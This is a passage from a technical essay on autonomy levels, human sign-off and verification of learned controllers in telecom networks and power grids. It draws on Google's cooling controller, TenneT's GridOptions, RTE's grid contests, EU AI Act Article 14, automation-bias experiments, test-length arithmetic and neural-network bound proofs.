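On 3GPP's scale, the network falls between levels 3 and 4. The controller makes all the decisions, which is more than level 3 describes, but people do all the intent handling, which is less than level 4 describes. If the software began sending the operator a daily count of missed intervals, it would take over part of the intent handling and the network would reach level 4, even though the controller would divide capacity exactly as before.

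TM Forum's general wording points to level 3, because the controller works in one part of the network and the description of level 4 refers to a "cross-domain environment". In practice, however, TM Forum awards level 4 for tasks within a single domain, so the operator could probably apply for it. On EASA's scale, the choice between levels 2 and 3 depends on whether people really supervise the decisions. Nobody can supervise 2,880 decisions in a shift, so 3A is the more accurate grade. In terms of oversight modes, staff are "on the loop" while somebody watches the screen and "out of the loop" when the room is empty, and the operator is "in command" throughout.

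The scales also differ on whether people can overrule the system. Under 3GPP's rules, a decision that a person has reviewed takes precedence at every level, including level 5, whereas EASA's grade 3B describes automation that people cannot override. The term "fully autonomous" therefore doesn't establish whether an operator can still stop the system.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's data centre cooling controller is a rare documented case of a learned system that moved from advice to direct control. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that its neural networks had reduced the energy used for cooling by 40%. The software recommended settings, which staff then applied. *Safety-First AI for Autonomous Data Centre Cooling and Industrial Control*, DeepMind's 2018 account, explains that staff found this too laborious, so Google let the software apply the settings itself.

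Every five minutes, the software reads thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It chooses the combination with the lowest predicted use that satisfies the operators' safety limits, and discards actions whose effects it can't predict with enough confidence. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen actions against the limits again before applying them. If the plant breaks a limit, it returns automatically to a neutral state, with ordinary rules as a backup, and staff can switch out of AI control at any time. Operators also restricted the software to a narrower range of conditions than it could have used, accepting smaller energy savings for greater reliability.

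DeepMind reported, from its own measurements, a 12% improvement over the historical baseline at launch and about 30% after nine months. The 40% figure from 2016 came from a different comparison, so these figures don't show whether direct control saves more energy than advice, though it certainly changed the staff's workload.

Later reports give smaller savings for whole cooling systems. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo and colleagues at DeepMind and Google reported savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments at two commercial sites, run with the equipment maker Trane. Meta reported in 2024 that a learned controller in a pilot had cut supply-fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4%. The production data centre mentioned earlier, another of these later cases, saved 14–21%. Differences in climate, equipment and earlier tuning may account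 for much of the spread.

Google's system rose from about level 4 to about level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The possible harm rose much less, because the local control system could still block the software's actions before they reached the chillers, and could do so faster than a person reading a recommendation.

### What operators mean by level 4

Telecom operators announced many level 4 networks in 2026, but TM Forum validates individual "scenarios" rather than whole networks. A scenario combines one kind of work with one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio network. TM Forum's evaluation method has allowed this since *IG1252 Autonomous Network Levels Evaluation Methodology* (2021), which covers "a network, or part of a network". 3GPP's *Generic classification of autonomous network level* divides the work even more finely, splitting network optimisation into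 ten tasks. At level 1, the system executes adjustments and collects part of the data, and people do the other eight tasks.

Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) describes Australia's first Level 4 validation, which NBN Co earned with Ericsson in June. The validation covers service assurance for one service on the fixed wireless network and addresses atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades reception. The software predicts the degradation, finds its cause, applies a fix and can reverse it, all without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". All eight capability areas received the highest score, giving that scenario a level of 4.0.

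Other claims are similarly narrow:

| Operator | Task | Outside validation | Reported detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNB, Malaysia | Three of five categories of radio fault | Yes, partial | The three categories make up 98% of daily incidents, by DNB's count |
| TDC NET, Denmark | Saving energy in the radio network | Yes | About 5% less energy per gigabyte |
| Rakuten Mobile, Japan | Saving energy in the radio network | Yes | 20% less energy |
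| Telefónica, several countries | 12 use cases by the end of 2025 | Operator's own count | Includes planning new capacity in Brazil |

The details about DNB come from Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* (2026), those about TDC NET and Rakuten from the trade magazine Agile Telco (2026), and those about Telefónica from Computer Weekly's *Telefónica accelerates its transformation to autonomous networks* (2026). DNB's 98% figure isn't weighted by severity, so it doesn't show how much harm the remaining 2% of incidents could do.

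In June 2026, there were 40 validations at 17 operators, according to Telecoms Tech News. TM Forum's chief executive later put the total at 53 level 4 certifications at 20 providers, up from 15 at six a year earlier, according to TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026). Asian operators earned 87% of them.

Whole networks rank much lower. TM Forum places most operators between levels 2 and 3, while the research firm Dell'Oro, which Agile Telco cites, puts the industry at levels 1 to 2. An average level can also hide processes with little or no autonomy. Telefónica aims for an average of 3.75 by 2028. Sixteen equally weighted processes would reach that with twelve at level 4 and four at level 3, or with fifteen at level 4 and one entirely manual, at level 0.

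*DTW Ignite* (2025) explains that evaluators with TM Forum training first score the operator's data in an online tool, and that TM Forum's validation service then turns the scores into an independently audited result. The audit is an improvement, since TM Forum originally chose self-assessment, as the test laboratory EANTC noted in *Release of the Autonomous Networks Level 4 Industry Blueprint*. But TM Forum's members include the operators and the suppliers whose products it assesses. In March 2026, TM Forum (2026) announced a partnership with the Chinese research institute CAICT that adds tests on live networks for operators in China. Live tests are better evidence than documents, but even a tested level 4.0 indicates only how much of a task the software does, not how often it makes mistakes.

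People also remain in many of these systems. The research firm TeckNexus found that none of the 50 operators it follows had removed the human reviewer from exception handling, according to Telecoms Tech News. TM Forum's *Operationalizing intent-based autonomy at Level 4+* presents a demonstration in which software agents propose repairs, test them in a simulated copy of the network and then wait for a person's approval. On 3GPP's scale, a decision that needs a person's approval is shared, which is a feature of level 3. In the TM Forum report *IT with intent*, Ramsay (2026) concludes from such demonstrations that AI isn't yet mature enough to run closed loops without human governance.

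### Does a higher level need stronger evidence?

If two controllers differ only in their level of autonomy, the more autonomous one needs stronger evidence before it is used, because fewer people check its actions before they take effect and more of its errors reach the equipment. In practice, controllers also differ in how severe their errors are and how much time there is to stop them, and these differences can matter more than the level of autonomy.

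A simple model shows how the three combine. Let n be the number of decisions a year, p the chance that a decision is bad, m the chance that nobody stops a bad decision in time, and S the harm it then does. The expected harm is n × p × m × S. If the operator will accept harm of at most H a year, the evidence has to show that

p ≤ H / (n × m × S)

The autonomy level affects only m, and doesn't determine even that, because m also depends on how much time people have.

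Suppose one controller divides capacity among public-data users without human review, so m is 1, and each bad decision does 1 unit of harm. A second controller proposes capacity for emergency calls, and staff must approve each proposal. They catch 80% of bad proposals, so m is 0.2, but each one they miss does 100 units of harm. If both controllers make the same number of decisions and the operator accepts the same yearly harm from each, the second controller's error rate must be 20 times lower (0.2 × 100 = 20), so it needs stronger evidence even though it has less autonomy.

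Now suppose that staff have ten seconds for each approval instead of ten minutes, and catch no errors. The second controller's autonomy level is unchanged, but its error rate must now be 100 times lower than the first one's. These catch rates are invented, and real ones would have to come from studies of people supervising machines.

A lower level of autonomy can also cause harm. If a surge in emergency calls needs more capacity at once and approval takes a minute, six of the eight intervals that Goal 1 allows in a day pass before anything changes. Sharma and Pursiainen would automate tasks that are too fast for people, with safeguards, but require approval in advance where an error could do major harm. These two rules conflict when a decision is both urgent and dangerous, and the operator then has to compare the harm from the machine's errors with the harm from waiting.

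*Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024) sets out requirements for reinforcement learning, because EASA's guidance of early 2023 covered only supervised learning, in which software learns from examples with known answers. It sorts applications into four classes by criticality (the severity of the worst foreseeable consequence) and autonomy (how much authority the software has relative to its user). Class D is minor, C major, B hazardous and A catastrophic. When in doubt, the applicant has to assume the more serious class.

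Each class from D to A adds to the evidence required by the one before. For class D, the applicant shows that the software succeeds in the expected cases and declares that the training environment fairly represented the real one. Class C adds robustness tests across the full expected operating range and proof that the simulation resembles reality. For class B, the applicant must also identify and test the main sources of uncertainty and add safeguards against rare events. A neural-network controller may then use only tested combinations of state and action. Class A requires training in a safe real environment or a highly faithful simulation, safeguards that predict hazards, and a plan for undesirable actions.

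For the example network, a controller that handled only public data might fall into class D or C. If it also handled emergency calls, a bad division of resources could contribute to deaths, which suggests class B or A. The controller could be at 3GPP's level 4 in both cases. The rule about tested combinations would then be demanding. Each of the three services has a traffic and a delay measurement, and sorting each of these six measurements into ten bands gives a million possible states. At one interval per state, a simulator would have to cover about 116 days of operation, and the results would still reveal little about differences within a band.

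The scheme's requirements rely on phrases such as "a good degree of similarity", which two assessors could interpret quite differently, and Ribeiro and colleagues have not yet tried it on an application close to use. Autonomy is also hard to grade. Their survey of aviation research rates attitude control, which keeps an aircraft at the right angle, as highly critical but non-autonomous, although software that does this normally acts without human approval.

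The scheme does not list time to intervene as a separate criterion, but it matters for class D, where safety margins shrink and the human operator "can cover" the loss, because whether a person can do so depends on how long they have. A misallocation of capacity may be minor if staff can correct it within ten minutes, but the same error may not be minor during a surge, with callers waiting. An operator who uses the scheme should therefore record the available time with the class, and reclassify the application if that time shortens.

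## What operators sign off, and whether it protects

A sign-off is a recorded human approval. In the example network, approving every division of capacity would take 360 sign-offs an hour, so the operator has to approve something that changes less often.

### Five things to approve

| What a person approves | In the example network | How often | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal | Emergency-call delay under 50 ms in 99.9% of intervals | When service requirements change | The controller doesn't meet the goal |
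| Limits | Never fewer than 20 emergency units | Before unusual events | The controller chooses a poor division within the limits |
| A controller version | One set of trained parameters | After each retraining | Conditions arise that the tests left out |
| A class of actions | Any division that moves at most 10 units | Every few months | Small moves add up to a large one |
| A single action | Cutting public data to 5 units after an accident | Each time | The approver misjudges it |

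A controller limited to moving 10 units per interval can still cut the allocation for emergency calls from 60 units to 20 in 40 seconds, with each move staying within the approved class. The operator could prevent this by also limiting the total change over, say, ten minutes.

Approving a class of actions leaves only the exceptions for people to decide. If 1% of divisions fall outside the class, staff have 3.6 decisions an hour, which take 18 minutes at five minutes each. But exceptions cluster, because traffic changes most in an emergency. Twenty exceptions in the ten minutes after an accident would take 100 minutes of staff time. The operator therefore has to decide in advance what the network does while a proposal awaits approval. The network could keep the last division, or a fallback controller could give emergency calls a fixed 40 units. This choice probably matters more than the individual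 approvals, because it determines what happens in the first minutes of every emergency.

Grid engineers have begun to turn operators' objections to individual actions into limits on later ones. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed proposed grid configurations to operators and asked whether they would switch to each one and, if not, why. The answers became written constraints, so operators don't have to repeat the same objection to every later proposal. The method captures only the objections that operators raised to the examples they saw.

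### Before, during or after the action

Approval before action and a right of veto correspond to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If nobody responds, the controller goes ahead under a veto but not under an approval requirement. A veto does little good when the controller acts every ten seconds, but it can work well for a plan that staff receive the evening before.

Reviewing an action afterwards can only prevent later ones like it. Software can check every interval against the formulas, so people can look for what the formulas omit, such as telemetry that gets no capacity. Random sampling finds such faults slowly. If one interval in 1,000 has a fault, a sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including one, and reviewers need a sample of about 3,000 for a 95% chance. They will usually find faults sooner if they start with accidents and complaints.

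*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers examine behaviour over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. It adds a compliance layer, whose staff enforce laws and contracts. When a controller makes 360 decisions an hour, most of the useful human work is systemic oversight.

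### When approval protects

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe. For an approval to do either, the approver needs enough time, information that doesn't come from the controller, the competence to judge it, the authority to refuse, and a usable alternative. Experiments have studied the first three conditions, but mostly in simulated cockpits and in hospitals, so their numbers may not carry over to control rooms.

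Whether a person has enough time depends partly on their other tasks. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked 24 volunteers to steer a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel and supervise an automatic engine monitor that sometimes missed faults. The volunteers caught 82% of the missed faults when the monitor's reliability varied, but 33% when it was constant. In a second experiment, people who only had to supervise the monitor caught missed faults efficiently whether or not its reliability varied. Control-room staff who supervise a consistently reliable controller alongside other work are closer to the volunteers who caught 33%.

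Independent information helps only if people use it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flight task with fully reliable gauges. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it in about 65% of cases. Automation bias is this tendency to accept a machine's output over better evidence.

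Making people think before they see the machine's answer can reduce over-reliance on that answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such designs on 199 people and found less over-reliance than with ordinary explanations. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so good user ratings are poor evidence that an approval step protects anyone.

Competence protects only partly against wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. All groups classified about 80% correctly when the suggestions were correct, but when they were wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among inexperienced readers and 46% among very experienced readers.

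Competence can also fade. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, name over-reliance and deskilling among the most damaging risks for control rooms, but did not test this. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres and found that the share in which doctors detected at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the centres introduced AI for other examinations. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found their hand-flying largely intact, but many had trouble keeping track of their position or recognising failed instruments. A control-room drill that rehearses only manual switching could miss a similar loss of cognitive skills.

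The type of help also affects situation awareness, a person's grasp of what the system is doing and will do next. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but worsened awareness, and also worsened performance when the automation failed. These harms were most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. This is a reason to show operators an analysis of several options instead of one recommended action.

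Approval may still be useful, but adding a person may not improve decisions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone.

The case for giving staff authority and a usable alternative rests more on argument than on experiment. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Suppose a surge needs 60 emergency units, the controller proposes 50, and the only alternative is a fallback that provides 40. Staff can see that 50 is too few, but they approve it because refusing would leave them with 40.

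An operator can measure how well its staff catch bad proposals by inserting known bad ones into simulator sessions. If staff catch 16 out of 20, the estimated catch rate is 80%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%.

### GridOptions

Grid operators can relieve an overloaded line by changing how lines connect inside substations, which sends the current along other routes. This costs almost nothing, whereas paying power stations to change their output is expensive. But there are far too many combinations of connections for a person to explore. GridOptions, which TenneT uses in its Dutch control room, searches them by optimisation. Its way of presenting a decision would suit a learned controller, although it isn't one itself.

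*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covers nine substations in part of the 110-kilovolt grid. The software uses forecasts for the following day to calculate the load on every line at each time step under each permitted configuration, both with all equipment working and with any one element out of service. It keeps configurations that stay within the security limits for long periods, then links them into plans for the whole day.

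To build a plan, the software treats each configuration at each time as a point on a map and finds the cheapest route through the day. The cost combines five objectives:

1. Low line loading with all equipment working.
2. Low line loading after a failure.
3. Few switching times.
4. Few substations split into separate parts.
5. Small changes from one configuration to the next.

The software tries many random weightings of these objectives, since no single one is correct. It then selects 20 to 30 plans that score well and use different substations. The operator sees each plan's highest loading in each hour alongside the amount of switching it needs, and can open the results for each possible failure. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe this as giving evidence for and against each option. They argue that it reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, because operators weigh the options themselves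 instead of accepting or rejecting one recommendation.

Generating a new set of plans every day proved impractical because the calculations could take too long and operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can apply it. The first deployed version therefore tests a fixed shortlist of plans against each day's forecast. TenneT changes the shortlist less often, for example once a month, after evaluating new plans with the operators. Staff approve a class of actions about once a month and choose a single plan each evening, with time to study it.

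Viebahn and colleagues report that simple plans often reduce the load on congested lines by 10–20%. They don't report a trial comparing operators' decisions with and without the tool, so this figure describes the quality of the plans, not of the operators' decisions.

The design also gives operators too little independent information. Every option rests on the same forecast, so an error in the solar power forecast would make the evidence for all of them wrong. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want the tool to quantify its uncertainty and to let operators enter their own plans for comparison. Operators also can't choose a plan that the search missed. Measuring how much a shortlist leaves out would require an exact method, and *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) found no earlier one for this kind of planning.

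### A controller that has to ask for help

The French transmission operator RTE ran annual "Learning to Run a Power Network" contests from 2019 to 2023. Entrants submitted software agents to run a grid in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator that calculates the current on each line after every action. Since the first contest, agents have used a threshold on line loading to decide when to act, according to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026).

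The 2021 contest, described in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), also required agents to warn a human operator when they had little confidence in their own actions. Each warning had to name one of three regions of the grid. Each of the 24 test scenarios covered a week in five-minute steps. About once a day a simulated opponent disconnected a line, and a scenario ended early if any customers lost power.

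To stop agents from raising alarms constantly, the organisers modelled the operator's attention as a budget. Each alarm used 1 point, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of 3. An agent with a full budget could raise three alarms in a row, but then had to wait about 16 hours before raising another.

An alarm counted if it came 10 to 60 minutes before the failure, and the ideal was 35. An agent scored 100 for a scenario without a failure and −200 for a failure without a valid alarm. For a failure with a valid alarm t minutes ahead, the published formula is

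score = 100 × (1 − |35 − t| / 25) × F

where F is 1 for the right region and 0.67 for a wrong one. The alarm score made up 30% of the total and the cost of running the grid 70%.

The scores in the paper's results don't fit this formula. An alarm 20 minutes ahead that names the wrong region should earn 27 points, but the results list 42.7. The scores for all nine valid alarms fit a version that squares the fraction and sets F to two thirds for a wrong region. If that version was used, only one of the nine alarms named the right region, which agrees with the paper's comment that the agents were poor at locating failures.

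The two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of its eight. With so few failures, the winner's result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 91%. The winner averaged 0.63 alarms a day, which comes to about 80 alarms for five useful warnings if the average covers the days it ran. Some of the other alarms may have marked real dangers that the agent then resolved, but each would still have interrupted someone. Marot and colleagues concluded that neither agent was trustworthy enough yet.

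A further test suggests that better controllers are harder to supervise. Marot and colleagues attached the same alarm rule to an agent that did nothing and to one that simulated many corrective actions. The rule gave a successful alarm in 14 of 24 scenarios for the passive agent and 10 for the active one. After they improved the rule by simulating the loss of each vulnerable line, the figures rose to 21 and 13. The active agent had already dealt with the simple problems, and its remaining failures were more complex and harder to detect.

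In 2023 the agent had to give its alert before a line was attacked, if it expected not to cope with the loss for the next hour. RTE scored each attack as follows:

| | Grid survives the hour | Blackout within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Alert sent | −1 | +2 |
| No alert | +1 | −10 |

Let q be the chance of a blackout if the attack comes. An alert scores 3q − 1 on average and silence scores 1 − 11q, so an alert scores higher when q is above one in seven. The four numbers in the table therefore determine how cautious a well-trained agent will be. If the penalty for an unannounced blackout were 100 points instead of 10, an alert would score higher whenever q was above about one in 52, and the operator would receive many more alerts.

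In the contest scoring that RTE (2023) published, running the grid counted for 60%, alerts for 25% and use of renewable energy for 15%. The software firm Artelys reports in *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) that it won with 64.96 points to the runner-up's 64.11. The runner-up ran the grid slightly better and wasted less renewable energy, but lost because it scored 48.97 for alerts against Artelys' 61.13.

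No person took part in the scored runs of either contest. The results show how well software can warn of its own failures, but a human operator would still have to understand the alarm and find a remedy within about half an hour.

### AI4REALNET

AI4REALNET, a European project on power grids, railways and air traffic, is researching that human side. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 on a budget of about €4 million (AI4REALNET, 2026). Its framework, by Leyli-abadi and colleagues, has three forms of cooperation between people and software. Under full human control, the software provides analysis and may suggest actions, but a person carries out every action. In joint decision-making, both can act, so each needs information about the other's actions. Under full AI control, the software performs simple functions that operators understand and combine, and people can take back detailed control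 after a fault.

Staff approve individual actions under full human control and classes of actions under full AI control. Joint decision-making is the hardest to record, because the person and the software may both have changed the system before anyone reviews the result. GridOptions offers only full human control, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues would keep it that way until the tool has been shown to be reliable, robust and explainable.

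According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, the project has defined 62 indicators and 12 test scenarios, with protocols for measuring workload and trust. Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that the project is also releasing its grid assistant, AINETUS, as open-source software. Other operators could use it to run the kind of trial that GridOptions still lacks.

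### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, its autonomy and its setting. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
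- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system so that it comes to a safe stop.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties don't require a human decision before every action. The Act's rule that two people must confirm a result concerns remote biometric identification. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that fully automated operation remains lawful, and that oversight can include built-in constraints that the system can't override. The example network's controller could therefore divide capacity by itself and still comply, provided that staff can monitor it and stop it safely. Cutting off the radio service would be unsafe for emergency calls, so the stop control should switch to the fallback.

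The law covers competence and authority well, but Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't explicitly require information from outside the system. Its duty on automation bias may also achieve little by itself, since most students in the flight experiment followed the computer even though they had learned that their gauges were fully reliable.

### Should a human decision be mandatory?

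Supporters of a mandatory human decision cite responsibility first. RTE's 2020 paper argues that only people can reasonably provide the coordination, accountability and explanation that running a grid requires. Sharma and Pursiainen add that software trained on past data may behave unpredictably in a new kind of crisis, while people can at least reconsider what the problem is. In joint guidance published in December 2025, security agencies from several countries likewise advise limiting active AI control without a human in the loop.

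Critics reply that human sign-off may do little except delay decisions and provide a person to blame. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, so oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable. Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

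Whether approval makes things safer depends on quantities that an operator can estimate. It reduces total harm if

q × c × S > (1 − q) × f × R + D

where q is the share of proposals that are bad, c the share of those that staff catch, and S the harm that each catch prevents. On the other side, f is the share of good proposals that staff wrongly reject, R the harm from each such rejection, and D the average harm from delay per proposal.

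Suppose that 1% of proposals are bad, catching one prevents 100 units of harm, staff reject 5% of good proposals, each such rejection causes 4 units of harm, and delay causes 0.2 units per proposal. The right-hand side is then about 0.4 units per proposal. If staff catch 80% of bad proposals, approval prevents 0.8 units per proposal and is worth having. If they catch 33%, as in the engine-monitoring experiment, it prevents 0.33 units and does more harm than good. Approval can also do more harm than good if the controller improves. If only 0.4% of proposals are bad, approval prevents 0.32 units per proposal even when staff catch 80% of the bad ones.

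The responsibility argument still holds after this calculation, because a person can answer for a controller without approving each of its actions. Someone with authority can decide days ahead whether public data may drop to 25 units during a festival, after seeing a simulation and hearing from staff who disagree. If asked ten seconds before the first calls after an accident go through, the same person could only agree or guess. Rules should therefore require human decisions on goals, limits and controller versions in every case, but on single actions only where staff have enough time and their measured catch rate is high enough to justify the delay.

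## Verifying a controller before it is used

Before approving a controller version, an operator needs evidence of how it will behave. Engineers can run it and count the failures, prove a statement about its behavior on every input in some range, or compare it with controllers whose failure rates they know.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose that a controller fails in a share p of intervals and that failures in different intervals are independent. The chance of n intervals without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, an engineer makes the test long enough that a controller with rate p would pass only 5% of the time:

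(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For Goal 1 of the example network, p is 0.1% and n is 2,995 intervals, or 8.3 hours. When p is small, n is approximately 3/p. An engineer who decides beforehand to tolerate one miss needs about 4,740 intervals, or 13 hours, to make the same claim.

A test that tolerates no misses also rejects many good controllers. A controller that misses 0.05% of intervals, half the rate Goal 1 allows, has a 22% chance of passing.

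A 95% confidence level also does not mean that a controller that passed is 95% likely to be good. If a team trains and tests 20 versions that all miss 0.1% of intervals, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A team that selects a controller from many candidates should therefore retest it on new traffic.

An 8.3-hour test is too short, because intervals in a radio network aren't independent. A surge lasts for many intervals, and a controller that can't handle it will probably miss the delay target throughout. Suppose that conditions last for ten minutes at a time, and that the controller either meets the target in all 60 intervals or misses it in all 60. The 2,995 intervals then contain only about 50 separate trials, and 50 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 5.8%. Supporting the original claim would take 2,995 ten-minute blocks, or about 21 days. An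 8.3-hour test also has only about a 5% chance of including an event that happens once a week.

### Very low failure rates

Some failures matter even at rates far below 0.1%. If the operator wants emergency calls to lose service less than once in 10,000 hours, the same arithmetic gives about 30,000 failure-free hours, or 3.4 years. The traffic, the equipment and the controller would all change in that time.

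*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies this reasoning to software whose failure could kill people. A typical target for such software in aviation is one failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing would take about 342,000 years, or 342 years with 1,000 copies running at once. Extrapolating from the decline in failures as programmers fix faults doesn't help, because failures would take far too long to become that rare.

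Running several separately written versions could make failures much rarer if the versions fail independently. Two versions that each fail in one hour out of 30,000 would then fail in the same hour once in 900 million hours. But confirming independence at that rate would take as much testing as the engineer hoped to avoid, and experiments had already shown that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. Two controllers trained in the same simulator would probably both miss anything the simulator left out.

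In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by working out how much confidence a failure-free test justifies. If a tester initially considers all failure rates equally likely and then sees t hours without a failure, the chance of a further x hours without one is t / (t + x). After 30,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 30,000 is therefore only 50%. A tester can be more confident only with good reasons, from outside the test, to expect a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini considered experience with similar systems, good development practice and formal proof, but doubted that any of them could justify the most extreme reliability targets.

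For these reasons, tests alone are not enough to rule out a failure that should practically never happen. Testing may still work for Goal 1, which allows one miss in every thousand intervals.

### From the simulator to the plant

A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time can simulate 30,000 hours of operation in 30 hours. However, the result applies only to the controller in the simulator, and the test misses any failures caused by events the simulator omits. Suppose it omits the loss of a neighbouring mast, which happens once in 5,000 hours and always makes the controller fail. The controller could run for a million simulated hours without failing, yet in the real network it would fail at least twice as often as the target of one failure in 10,000 hours allows.

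Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* that too little training data is not the only cause of this problem. Developers often train a network controller on artificial traffic in an emulator and expect it to work on the real internet, where conditions change according to different rules. The usual mathematical guarantees for machine learning don't apply, because they assume the same conditions in training and use. Even a controller trained in the network where it will work can encounter new routes and traffic sources.

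*A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (2022) proposes combining simulations at several levels of detail before deployment, then monitoring the controller in use. For the example network, an engineer could search millions of hours of low-detail simulation for problems and replay the worst cases in a detailed model of the radio equipment. Running the controller in shadow mode, as the hotel designers did, tests it on real inputs, but only a trial on the plant can show how the network would respond to its commands.

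Engineers who test ordinary software can measure how much of the code their tests exercised, which partly shows what the tests missed. For the most critical software in civil aircraft, the tests must drive every decision in the code to each of its possible outcomes. Goodloe explains in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that this measure doesn't transfer to neural networks, because their behaviour comes from the parameters and the code has few interesting branches. Testers can instead require that their inputs activate every neuron, but this is easy to achieve and reveals little.

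### Carrying bounds through a neural network

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results to get a number z. In the common ReLU design, it then outputs z if z is positive and zero otherwise. If an engineer knows the range of every input, simple arithmetic gives the range of every neuron in the next layer, and repeating this for each layer gives the range of the output.

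Suppose that the example network's controller contains a single neuron and gives emergency calls

20 + max(0, 0.6d − 0.2s)

units, where d is emergency demand and s is telemetry demand. The operator requires at least 35 units whenever d is 40 or more. If s is at most 40, then 0.6d is at least 24 and 0.2s is at most 8. The neuron's output is at least 16, and emergency calls get at least 36 units. This proves the requirement for every combination of demands in the range, including those that no test has tried.

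If telemetry demand s can reach 60, then 0.2s can reach 12 and the allocation can fall to 32, which breaks the requirement. The calculation also gives a counterexample, d = 40 and s = 60, that an engineer can run to confirm the failure. The requirement holds for all d of 40 or more only if s is at most 45. A proof of this kind therefore depends on the limit for telemetry demand, which nobody can prove from the network's parameters because it describes the outside world.

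With more neurons, the bounds become too cautious. Suppose that the controller has two neurons and gives emergency calls

20 + max(0, 0.8d − 0.2s) − max(0, 0.2d)

units. For d between 40 and 100 and s up to 40, this is the same rule as before, so the true minimum is still 36. But the first neuron's output is at least 24 (at d = 40), while the second's may reach 20 (at d = 100). Adding up the bounds gives 20 + 24 − 20 = 24 units, which is too low to prove anything. The calculation has combined two values of d that can't occur together.

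The remedy is to split the range and treat each part separately:

| Emergency demand d | First neuron at least | Second neuron at most | Proved allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 45 | 24 | 9 | 35 |
| 45 to 55 | 28 | 11 | 37 |
| 55 to 100 | 36 | 20 | 36 |

All three parts meet the requirement, so the proof succeeds. Verification tools automate this process, called branch and bound. Other tools translate the network into equations and search for an input that breaks the requirement. If the search shows that no such input exists, the requirement holds. If it finds one, the engineer has a counterexample. If it runs out of time, it is still unknown whether the requirement holds.

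Verifiers often run out of time. Each ReLU neuron either passes its sum on or outputs zero, so a network with 48 neurons has up to 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, combinations to rule out. Good bounds eliminate most of them early, but the worst-case running time of every known method still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Proof over repeated steps

A proof that covers every possible input to a controller holds at every step, however long the controller runs. This is enough for a requirement on single decisions, such as the 35-unit requirement above, but not when harm builds up over time, as when a backlog of calls grows until delay passes 50 milliseconds.

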